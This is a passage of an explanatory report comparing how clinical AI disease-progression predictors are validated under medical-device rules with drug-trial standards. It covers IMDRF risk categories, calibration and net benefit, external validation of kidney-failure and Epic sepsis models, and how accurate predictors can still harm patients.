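# Validating Clinical AI Prediction Tools: Medical-Device Rules Compared with Drug-Trial Standards

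## What a disease-progression predictor is and what must be shown about it

A disease-progression predictor is software that estimates how likely a patient's illness is to get worse, and how soon. Some predictors are short formulas that a doctor could work out by hand from a few test results. Others are machine-learning models, in which a computer finds the formula by fitting it to past patients' records. Both kinds produce an estimate, and someone must then decide how to act on it.

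Regulators treat most disease-progression predictors as medical devices or do not regulate them. A company can often sell a predictor after showing only that its predictions are accurate, whereas the maker of a new medicine must normally show in controlled trials that patients do better on it. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether showing accuracy is enough.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of device regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) defines software as a medical device (SaMD) as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. This includes a risk calculator on a clinic's computer but not the program that runs an infusion pump. A product's intended use is the purpose its maker gives it in the specifications and instructions, including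 what the tool does, in which patients, and who acts on the result. Most regulatory duties follow from the intended use.

### One tool, from blood test to outcome

Suppose a company builds a machine-learning model for chronic kidney disease, the gradual loss of kidney function that affects about a tenth of adults. The model uses a patient's age, sex and a few laboratory results to estimate the chance of kidney failure, meaning dialysis or a transplant, within five years. If the estimate is above 5%, the family doctor considers referring the patient to a kidney specialist.

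This kidney tool is invented, but similar tools are in use. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation computes the same five-year risk from age, sex, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood) and the amount of the protein albumin in the urine. Since 2021, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, has advised family doctors to refer patients whose risk on the equation exceeds 5%. Only 1–4% of people with chronic kidney disease ever need dialysis or a transplant, according to *Potential impact of NICE guidelines on referrals from primary care to nephrology*, so it is useful to sort them by risk.

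A predictor can fail to improve patients' health at several stages, starting with missing inputs. Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the kidney failure risk equation*, examined the records of 109,543 people in Greater Manchester with moderate to severe kidney disease and found that 39.9% had no urine albumin result in more than five years, so the equation could not calculate their risk. Among 71,383 patients with five to six years of follow-up, 680 went on to dialysis or a transplant, and 446 of them had no urine result in the year follow-up began, so even a perfect equation would have missed them.

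Even a tool that calculates correctly will give an inaccurate score if its inputs are inaccurate. Laboratories usually estimate the filtration rate from creatinine, a waste product that depends partly on muscle. The *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), from the international kidney-guideline body KDIGO, lists bodybuilding, amputation, malnutrition and steroid use among the causes of inaccurate estimates.

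A risk score may also be inaccurate for some patients. KDIGO warns that equations developed in people with moderate to severe kidney disease may not hold in people at the early stages. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation does not account for the chance that a patient dies before reaching kidney failure, and in Greater Manchester death was usually more likely. Among patients with a score above 20%, 40.4% died and 20.1% reached dialysis or a transplant. Among those with a score from 5% to 20%, 35.9% died and only 2.0% reached dialysis or a transplant, less than half the 5% predicted at the bottom of that range. Part of the shortfall must come from people who died of something else before their kidneys could fail.

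A chosen threshold turns the score into a recommendation. KDIGO sets the threshold for specialist referral at a five-year risk of 3–5%, and suggests starting to prepare for dialysis or a transplant when the two-year risk is above 40%. In the Manchester data, a 5% referral threshold would have selected 2,878 of the 30,197 patients with a score. Of those 2,878, 202 reached dialysis or a transplant, as did 32 patients below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the 32, but it would also refer many more people who will never need a specialist clinic. *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* notes that small changes in referral criteria can change referral rates considerably and lengthen waiting times.

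A doctor who sees a score of 8% may refer the patient, repeat the test in six months, or do nothing. The doctor may also trust a wrong score because a computer produced it, which psychologists call automation bias.

Any benefit from the kidney tool has to come through treatment, and good drugs exist. KDIGO gives SGLT2 inhibitors, originally diabetes drugs, its strongest grade of recommendation for many adults with kidney disease. But its criteria for prescribing them are levels of filtration and urine albumin, along with diabetes or heart failure, and do not include predicted risk. A doctor may therefore be able to decide on the prescription from two of the tool's inputs, without looking at the score. If the doctor already follows the guideline, the tool has to help in some other way, perhaps by prompting a prescription that a busy practice had overlooked or by getting dialysis planning started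 in time.

The last link is the patient's outcome, which comes years later. A patient who gets the right drug can still lose kidney function, or can keep kidney function and die of heart disease.

### Correct, accurate, helpful

Someone deciding whether to rely on the kidney tool needs to know whether the software computes correctly, whether its predictions come true, and whether using it helps patients. These are separate questions because software can compute correctly and still predict badly, or predict well without helping anyone.

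IMDRF, in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), divides clinical evaluation into three parts that only roughly match these questions. *Valid clinical association* means that evidence ties the software's output to the condition. For the kidney tool, the maker needs evidence that a score based on filtration and albumin is associated with later kidney failure, which can come from published studies or professional guidelines. Accurate predictions require this association, but it does not show that this particular model makes them. *Analytical validation* means that the software reliably turns its inputs into the right output, which matches the question of whether it computes correctly. *Clinical validation* means that use of the output will "achieve your intended purpose in your target population". It covers the accuracy of the predictions and may or may not cover whether using them helps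 patients.

KidneyIntelX.dkd, a Renalytix product, sorts adults with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease into low, moderate and high risk of a lasting decline in kidney function. It combines measurements of three blood proteins with three routine laboratory results using a random forest, a machine-learning method that pools many decision trees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summarizes its review of the evidence in *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for KidneyIntelX.dkd*.

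Renalytix gathered analytical evidence for its test by simulating how far measurement error could change the result. Using data from 657 patients, it simulated each patient's test 100 times, with the worst imprecision it could find for every input. About 89% of the low results, 90% of the moderate and 86% of the high stayed at the same level, and no patient moved from low to high.

To check the accuracy of the predictions, the company ran the test on stored blood samples from the same 657 people and looked up what had happened to them over a period of up to five years. Kidney function had fallen by at least 40%, and stayed down, in 4.6% of the low group, 16.7% of the moderate group and 41.8% of the high group. Only 55 people were in the high group, so the true figure there could be from about 29% to 56%, but the ordering of the groups is clear. The study could not show whether patients do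 better when their doctor has the result, because the samples stayed in a biobank until the company analyzed them and no doctor had a score to act on.

IMDRF's clinical validation nominally covers benefit, since it defines a "clinically meaningful" output in terms of a positive impact on the health of a person or a population. But the outcomes it accepts include ones related to the software's own function, such as the prediction of risk. Most of the measures it suggests are accuracy figures, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that a test catches). It also lists clinical usability and two measures closer to benefit, the number needed to treat and the number needed to harm, which count how many patients must receive an intervention for one to benefit or be harmed. A maker can also rely on existing studies instead of running a new one.

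The larger gap is that the maker chooses the "intended purpose". If the kidney tool's stated purpose is to help doctors assess risk, an accurate assessment fulfils it, and nobody has to show that fewer people end up on dialysis. Real intended-use statements read this way. Roche's product page *Kidney Klinrisk Algorithm* describes a machine-learning predictor with a European CE mark as an aid in assessing the risk of significant kidney decline within up to five years. The page also lists earlier treatment and fewer unnecessary referrals as benefits, with an asterisk that leads to the words "aspirational claims".

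IMDRF offers this framework as a set of principles for each country to adopt, so it binds no one directly. The FDA published its own version as guidance in 2017 and withdrew it on January 7, 2026, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reported in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). European Commission guidance on evidence for medical software uses some of the same concepts.

### The risk grid

How much evidence a tool needs should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. IMDRF's 2014 document sorts software into four categories for this purpose, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information influences the decision.

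| Role of the information | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Information used to treat or diagnose leads to immediate or near-term action. Information used to drive management guides the next test or treatment, and IMDRF includes helping to predict disease risk in this category. Information used only to inform does not trigger near-term action.

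The kidney tool drives management, since its score prompts a referral. The seriousness of the condition is harder to classify. Chronic kidney disease is often slow and manageable without being curable, which is close to IMDRF's description of a non-serious condition. But it can also end in dialysis, and IMDRF counts a need for major treatment as one sign of a critical condition. IMDRF's worked examples suggest treating it as serious, the middle level. They put software that combines test results into recommendations about kidney function in category II, along with a risk score for stroke or heart disease. A colorectal cancer risk score for high-risk people is in category III. Category II is the best fit for the kidney tool as described, though there would be a good case for putting a version meant for timing transplant preparation in people close to kidney failure in category III.

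A few words in the intended-use statement can change who checks the evidence. In its 2017 document, IMDRF treats independent review of the evidence as more important for software that drives management in critical conditions, and less important where the condition is only serious. Where independent review is less important, the company's own staff can review the evidence. Even where it is more important, IMDRF accepts internal experts, provided they have no conflict of interest and no significant part in development. The grid is not a legal classification, and IMDRF (2025) has since built on it in a document about risks specific to software.

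### Detectors, drugs and predictors

Software that looks for bleeding on a brain scan detects a current condition, so a radiologist can check its result the same day. Checking the kidney tool's prediction takes five years, and few studies follow every patient for that long. Follow-up in the KidneyIntelX.dkd study averaged about 3.4 years, so Renalytix had to estimate the five-year rates with a statistical method that uses each patient's record for as long as it lasts. The company estimated that 66.9% of the high-risk group would decline within five years, compared with the 41.8% it had observed declining during follow-up.

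Treatment also makes a prediction harder to check. Suppose the kidney tool gives a woman a 30% risk, her doctor starts an SGLT2 inhibitor, and her kidneys keep working. No one can tell from her record whether the score was wrong or the drug worked. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, call this performative prediction, because the tool's output changes what clinicians do and therefore changes the data later used to judge it. Software that detects a bleed on a scan does not have this problem, since flagging the bleed does not change whether it was there.

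A predictor differs from a drug in how it affects patients. IMDRF's definition of a medical device excludes products that work mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. An SGLT2 inhibitor acts on a patient's kidneys whatever the doctor believes about it, whereas a risk score acts only through people's decisions. The same software may therefore help in a clinic with specialist appointments available and achieve nothing in one without them. Fosset and colleagues note that it can even stop helping while its accuracy holds steady, if clinicians change their routines and alerts no longer lead to action.

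Researchers usually test whether using a tool helps by running a randomized controlled trial. They randomly assign patients, clinicians or whole hospitals to use the tool or do without it, and then compare outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the tool, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is evidence that the tool caused it. For the kidney tool, half of a region's practices might receive scores while the other half referred patients as before. The trial would have to be large and long, because fewer than 1 in 100 of the Manchester patients with a score reached dialysis or a transplant in five to six years.

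Fosset and colleagues fear that conventional trials take so long that the software is outdated by the time results arrive. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented revised guidance on decision-support software in January 2026 as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, fear that tools will spread through hospitals before anyone has shown that they benefit patients. These two concerns are evidently compatible, since the physician and researcher Leo Anthony Celi co-wrote both the Fosset and Abulibdeh papers.

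## Testing whether the predictions are accurate in new patients

Almost any prediction tool looks accurate on the patients whose records its developers used to build it, so the harder test is whether it is accurate for other patients. Researchers test this in stages, starting with patients much like the original ones and ending with live data from the clinic that will use the tool. They call every stage validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) consider the word unhelpful in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* because it suggests that a model has met some agreed standard, when the acceptable amount of error is a matter of judgement and a model can do well in one hospital and badly in another.

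### Ranking patients and getting the risks right

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), also called the c statistic. For a model that predicts kidney failure, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient whose kidneys failed than to a randomly chosen patient whose kidneys did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a value of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly. A good value depends on the field. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, note that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, while 0.6 might be high where the outcome is hard to predict.

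The AUC does not depend on whether the predicted risks are accurate. If a programming error halved every risk the kidney tool produced, the ranking would stay the same and so would the AUC. But a patient with a true risk of 8% would get a score of 4% and fall below the 5% referral threshold.

Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed rates: among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should go on to kidney failure. Researchers plot observed against predicted risk across the whole range, and summarize the plot by fitting an equation:

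log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds predicted by the model

To check calibration, statisticians fit a logistic regression of the observed outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks, where the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p/(1−p)). The coefficient on the log-odds is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The calibration intercept is the intercept of the same regression with the slope fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a positive value means that the model underestimates risk overall.

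A model can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Riley and colleagues built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 2,188 patients from a large trial, then tested it on the trial's other 38,642. The AUC was 0.81, and the number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted, but the slope was 0.72. Among patients with predicted risks above 30%, the real risks were 5 to 30 percentage points lower than predicted. Riley and colleagues still thought the model might be useful, because doctors would treat patients at high and very high risk similarly. Calibration was also good between 5% and 10%, where a treatment decision is more likely to depend on the predicted risk.

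### Putting a price on false alarms

Once a clinic sets a threshold, it can use simpler measures of accuracy. Suppose a hospital group enrols patients in an intensive monitoring programme if the kidney tool predicts a risk of 20% or more. Of 1,000 patients, 100 progress to kidney failure within five years. The tool flags 150 patients, 60 of them correctly. Its sensitivity, the share of progressing patients whom it flags, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Its specificity, the share of the other 900 whom it does not flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who progress, is 60 out of 150, or 40%.

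Whether 60 correct flags are worth 90 false alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Net benefit puts the two on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1−t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and t is the risk threshold. The last term weights false positives against true positives. A clinic that enrols patients at a 20% risk accepts four unnecessary enrolments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive. For the kidney tool, this gives a net benefit of 0.060 − 0.090 × 0.25 = +0.0375, equivalent to finding 37.5 patients whose disease will progress in every 1,000, with no false positives. Enrolling nobody has a net benefit of zero, and enrolling everybody has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 = −0.125, so the tool is better than either. Because clinics may reasonably choose different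 thresholds, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of them in a graph called a decision curve.

Now suppose the group extends the tool to family practices, where only 20 in 1,000 patients progress, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Per 1,000 patients | 100 progress | 20 progress |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 60 | 12 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 11% |
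| Net benefit at t = 20% | +0.0375 | −0.0125 |

In the practices, using the tool is worse than using no tool. Net benefit is positive only when the positive predictive value exceeds the threshold, and here the value is 11% and the threshold is 20%. The tool is also miscalibrated for these patients, since it gave every flagged patient a risk of at least 20%. Correcting the risks downward would leave fewer people above the threshold and could make the tool worth using again.

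Riley and colleagues describe net benefit as a measure of clinical utility, but calculating it requires assuming that enrolling a patient whose disease progresses helps that patient.

### From the developers' data to the clinic

Internal validation, which uses the developers' own dataset, is mainly a check for overfitting. A flexible model fitted to a few hundred patients will pick up chance patterns in their records as well as real ones, and the chance patterns will not recur in other patients. Collins and colleagues measured this effect using records of 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 trial. They predicted death within 28 days from 14 variables, ten of which were pure noise, and fitted the model repeatedly to samples of 200 to 10,000 patients. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. In small samples, the AUC measured on the patients used to fit the model ranged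 from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average it was much too high.

Developers can correct for this without finding new patients. In bootstrapping, they draw a random sample from their own dataset, in which some patients appear several times and others not at all, and repeat the entire model-building process on it. They compare the resulting model's AUC in that sample with its AUC in the full dataset. After many repetitions, the average gap is an estimate of how much the original AUC was inflated. If the kidney tool's AUC was 0.85 and the average gap was 0.04, the corrected AUC is 0.81.

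Many developers set aside a random portion of their patients for testing, which Collins and colleagues advise against. In a small dataset, the split leaves too few patients to build the model and too few to test it. In a large dataset, there is little overfitting to detect. Developers can also split the data again if they dislike the result.

Internal validation can also miss an error called leakage. Suppose the records behind the kidney tool include prescriptions that doctors wrote only after a patient's kidneys had begun to fail. The model will rely on those prescriptions, and it will look just as accurate in the patients held back for testing because their records include them too. But the prescriptions will not exist yet when a doctor needs the prediction. The remedy is to check when each input entered the record. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term data leakage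 for a related fault, in which information from the development data gets into the test, for instance when some of a patient's visits are used for development and others for testing.

In external validation, researchers run the finished model, unaltered, on patients whose data were not used to build it. They are most likely to find errors caused by a different mix of patients. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation has had more such tests than most predictors. *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* reports that its AUC was 0.91 in the original validation, among Canadian patients who attended kidney clinics between 2001 and 2008, and 0.88 across 31 cohorts from several countries. The paper also introduces an equation that does not need the urine albumin test and has an AUC of 0.94. That figure comes only from the data source used to build the equation, and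 the paper lists the lack of external validation as a limit on wider use.

The AUC can also rise in a new population without the model being any better, because it depends on how varied the patients are. A population with many plainly healthy people contains many pairs of patients who are easy to rank by risk. *Development and Validation of a Canadian Prediction Equation for Incident CKD* describes a model that predicts the onset of kidney disease rather than its progression. One version had a one-year AUC of 0.87 in Manitoba, where it was developed, and 0.93 in a validation cohort of 7.7 million people in Ontario.

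Developers with data from several hospitals can preview this kind of test by leaving out one hospital at a time, building the model on the rest and testing it on the one they left out. Testing in a later period at the same hospital shows only whether changes in patients, treatment or record-keeping have already made the model less accurate. It is a weak guide to performance elsewhere, since the laboratory and most of the doctors are the same. A clinic planning to use the kidney tool would therefore do well to test it on its own recent patients, even if the published figures are good.

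### The silent trial

All of these tests can use old records, which already include late results and corrections. In a working clinic, a urine result may arrive three days after the blood result, or a laboratory may change its units without notice. A silent trial tests the model under these conditions by running it on current patients, as in routine use, without showing clinicians the output. Researchers can count how often the model fails to produce a score and how many patients it would flag per week. Later, they can compare its predictions with what happened, and the scores cannot have altered those outcomes because nobody acted on them.

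Missing blood counts caused a problem of this sort in a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer, Epic Systems, found that scores in a patient's first hour varied widely if no blood count was available, and recommended ignoring them. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed that advice when they tested the model at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They therefore had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria before a usable score existed, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases.

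A silent trial of the kidney tool lasting a few months could reveal faulty inputs and an unworkable number of referrals, but it could not show whether the five-year predictions are accurate. That evidence must come from patients tested at least five years ago, and treatment may have changed since then.

### Censoring, deaths and five-year predictions

Some patients move away, change doctors, or join a study only two years before it ends. If their kidneys were still working when follow-up stopped, statisticians call their records censored, because nobody knows what happened next. Counting these patients as free of kidney failure would make the observed risk too low. Leaving them out would usually make it too high, because a patient whose kidneys fail in the second year has a complete record even if the study ends soon afterward. Survival methods like the one Renalytix used avoid both errors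 if patients who leave have the same later risk as similar patients who stay. To check calibration, Riley and colleagues recommend plotting a smooth curve at a stated time, such as five years, instead of the common practice of sorting patients into ten groups, which can hide errors among the few patients at highest risk.

Death from another cause must be handled differently, because a patient who has died can no longer develop kidney failure. Statisticians call such a death a competing event. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients die of heart disease soon after their first visit, and that 6 of the remaining 60 develop kidney failure within five years. An analyst who treats the deaths as censoring will report a risk of 6 in 60, or 10%, which is what the risk would be if nobody died of anything else. Of all 100 patients, 6% develop kidney failure, and this is the figure a doctor usually needs when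 planning care.

The developers of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation censored patients at death. *The kidney failure risk equation in people with CKD and multimorbidity* addresses this problem with analyses that count death as a competing event. It also checks the equation separately in people with and without several long-term illnesses.

The Greater Manchester records that Stewart and colleagues analysed in 2026 provide a recent external test of the equation. At the 5% referral threshold, their counts give a sensitivity of 86% (202 of the 234 patients who reached dialysis or a transplant) and a positive predictive value of 7%. Using a 5% threshold implies accepting 19 unnecessary referrals for each needed one, so the net benefit is (202 − 2,676/19)/30,197, or about +0.002. This is equivalent to making two needed referrals per 1,000 patients and no unnecessary ones. The gain is small, but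 referring every patient would give a net benefit of about −0.044. The gain came entirely from patients with scores above 20%. Too few patients with scores between 5% and 20% reached dialysis or a transplant to justify referring them at that ratio, so including them lowered the net benefit. This calculation counts only kidney failure, and a referral may help a patient in other ways. Specialist care may also have prevented some kidney failures.

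A validation should also use the score the way doctors will. If a laboratory reports the equation's result automatically, a patient gets a new prediction with every test. *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* reproduced this by creating a separate record for each creatinine or albumin measurement and following each one until dialysis, transplant, death or the end of the data.

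### How many patients a validation needs

A validation study must be large enough to distinguish a good model from a bad one. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) took a model of deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, assumed that its predictions were perfectly calibrated, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies, so a single study of this size could make a perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

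The old rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients who have the outcome and 100 who do not, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues prefer to choose how precise each measure must be and calculate the number of patients from that. For the ratio of observed to predicted events, the calculation is short:

n = (1 − φ)/(φ × SE²)

Here φ is the share of patients who have the outcome, and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. Estimating the ratio to within about 20% either way requires an SE of about 0.1. The study then needs 900 people if 10% of the kidney tool's patients progress, and 4,900 if 2% do. The number who progress is nearly the same, 90 and 98, so the larger study needs the extra recruits mainly to include enough of these patients.

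Other measures need their own sample-size calculations, and the study must be large enough to meet the highest requirement. For the COVID-19 model, where 43% of patients deteriorated, this was 949 patients for the calibration slope, compared with 423 for the observed-to-predicted ratio and 347 for the AUC. Narrowing the target for the slope by a third would have raised the requirement to 2,137 patients, with only a slight improvement in the calibration curve. No simple formula exists for outcomes that develop over years, with censoring, so researchers simulate studies of different sizes until the results are steady enough.

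Predicting over a longer period can reduce the number of patients needed, because more of them have the outcome in that time. In the study of the kidney equation in people with several illnesses, the minimum sample size was 4,482 people for two-year predictions and 1,884 for five-year predictions, with just over 100 kidney failures in each case.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis predictor within that software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had properly tested it. Because the tool predicts sepsis hours ahead rather than years ahead, external validation was far quicker than it would be for a kidney predictor.

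In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

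Later writers sometimes give a much lower detection rate. Fosset and colleagues, for example, write that the model identified only 7% of sepsis cases. In the original paper, that 7% refers to 183 patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. The figure is important because an alert might have added to what clinicians were already doing for these patients, but it is not the model's sensitivity.

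Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes alone and was "imprecise". The objection applies to any predictor, because billing codes record what hospital staff charged for, sometimes long after the patient fell ill.

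Other hospitals' results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs for the first version from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, the sensitivity was 14.7%, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The warnings may have come so late because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises afterwards.

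Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different machine-learning method, and each hospital system tunes it on its own past patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it was trained using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction. The four-system study by Wong, Currey and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital encounters and ran the old version in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version was better at every site.

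The new version still produces many false alarms. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The share of alerts that are false also depends on patient mix. MetroHealth in Cleveland had higher specificity than Oregon Health & Science University (96% against 88%) but a lower positive predictive value (20% against 26%), because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

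These figures count a patient as correctly flagged if the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began. When the researchers judged each 15-minute score separately, sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of the high scores. Both ways of counting are valid, but a nurse who answers every alert will see a rate of correct alerts closer to the second figure unless the hospital silences repeats. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

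### What studies should report, and what they do report

Readers can judge a validation only if the researchers describe it fully. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a report on a prediction model should include, whether the model is a regression formula or a neural network. Researchers should say where the data came from, what treatments patients received, how they chose the sample size and how they handled missing values. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups such as ethnic groups, and explain how others can obtain the model or why they cannot. TRIPOD+AI is a guide to reporting, so a bad study can still satisfy it if the researchers report the study's faults.

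PROBAST+AI is the companion tool for judging quality. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether each input would have been available at the time of use, whether the analysis dealt properly with censored patients, whether the researchers avoided data leakage, and whether they assessed calibration and net benefit as well as discrimination. Reviewers use the answers to judge the risk of bias, meaning the chance that the reported accuracy is systematically wrong. They judge applicability separately, because even a flawless study of hospital patients may have little bearing on a tool for family doctors. Moons and colleagues hope that regulators will use PROBAST+AI when companies submit predictive software, but neither document is law.

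The reviews that Moons and colleagues drew on found that most studies of AI prediction models were badly reported and at high risk of bias. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* examined 53 studies and found that they met 34% of the reporting items on average. Machine-learning studies met 28% and conventional ones 38%, but the comparison is not quite fair because the review scored the machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI, which appeared four years into the pandemic, and the conventional ones against its 2015 predecessor.

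Studies often omit calibration. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, could extract an AUC from 64 studies but found calibration in only 38, some assessment of clinical utility in 37 and a prospective evaluation in three. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia*, which concerns age-related muscle loss, 10 of 28 studies reported calibration. These gaps are serious for tools that act on a risk threshold, because a tool with a good AUC can still produce scores that send the wrong number of people for treatment.

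External validation is becoming more common but is still uncommon overall. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* counted 4,354 publications on clinical prediction models in 2025. A keyword search found mentions of external validation in 13.9% of the abstracts, up from 1.3% in 2007. Those figures may be too high, because when researchers read in full 90 papers from 2021 that the search had picked out, 18.9% only discussed external validation as future work. Testing by independent researchers is rarer still. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, a review of models for use after diabetes in pregnancy, found 103 models, 12 of which had been externally validated. Nine of the 12 validations used later patients from the same centre, and none was done by researchers independent of the developers.

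## Why an accurate predictor can still harm patients

An accurate predictor can still harm patients if it leads doctors to change whom they treat. A validation study on past patients cannot detect this harm, because it measures how well the model predicts outcomes under the care those patients received. *From algorithms to action* notes that such a model's risk estimates assume doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when acting on a model makes patients worse off and when the usual measures of accuracy fail to show it.

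### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

The paper's main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model predicts worse survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital now withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help and still gives it to patients who don't benefit.

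The numbers below are invented to show what happens to the AUC. Half of the tumours grow slowly and half grow fast.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 50% | 30% |
| Average survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

This model can make only two predictions, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, as the 2023 preprint of the paper shows. Under the old policy, 120 of the 200 patients survived, 70 of them with slow-growing tumours, and 80 died, 50 of them with fast-growing tumours. The model had therefore put 58% of the survivors in the better group and 62.5% of those who died in the worse group, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Under the new policy, both figures were 70%, so the AUC was 0.70. It rose because 20 more patients died, which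 widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

### What decides whether patients gain or lose

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case with one treatment, one outcome and one patient feature, x, each of which is either present or absent. They assume that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and that doctors now treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. They also assume that the mix of patients stays the same. Let π0(x) be 1 if patients in group x received treatment under the old policy and 0 if they did not, and let πf(x) be the same for the new policy. Let Y1 and Y0 be a patient's outcome with and without treatment. Then:

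change in the chance of the outcome in group x = [πf(x) − π0(x)] × [p(Y1=1 | x) − p(Y0=1 | x)]

The first bracket is the change in treatment and the second is the effect of treatment. For the fast-growing tumours, their product is (0 − 1) × (0.50 − 0.30), or −20 percentage points. The model's accuracy on past patients does not appear in the equation, so a high AUC in external validation does not rule out harm.

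Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* if using it makes the outcome worse for some group of patients. In this simple case, that happens when doctors withdraw a treatment that was helping the group or start one that hurts it. They call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. They prove that a model is always self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, and never self-fulfilling if treatment lowers it in both. In the radiotherapy example, the predicted outcome is survival and treatment never reduces it, so the AUC could not fall.

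A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on which patients the doctors treat and what they did before:

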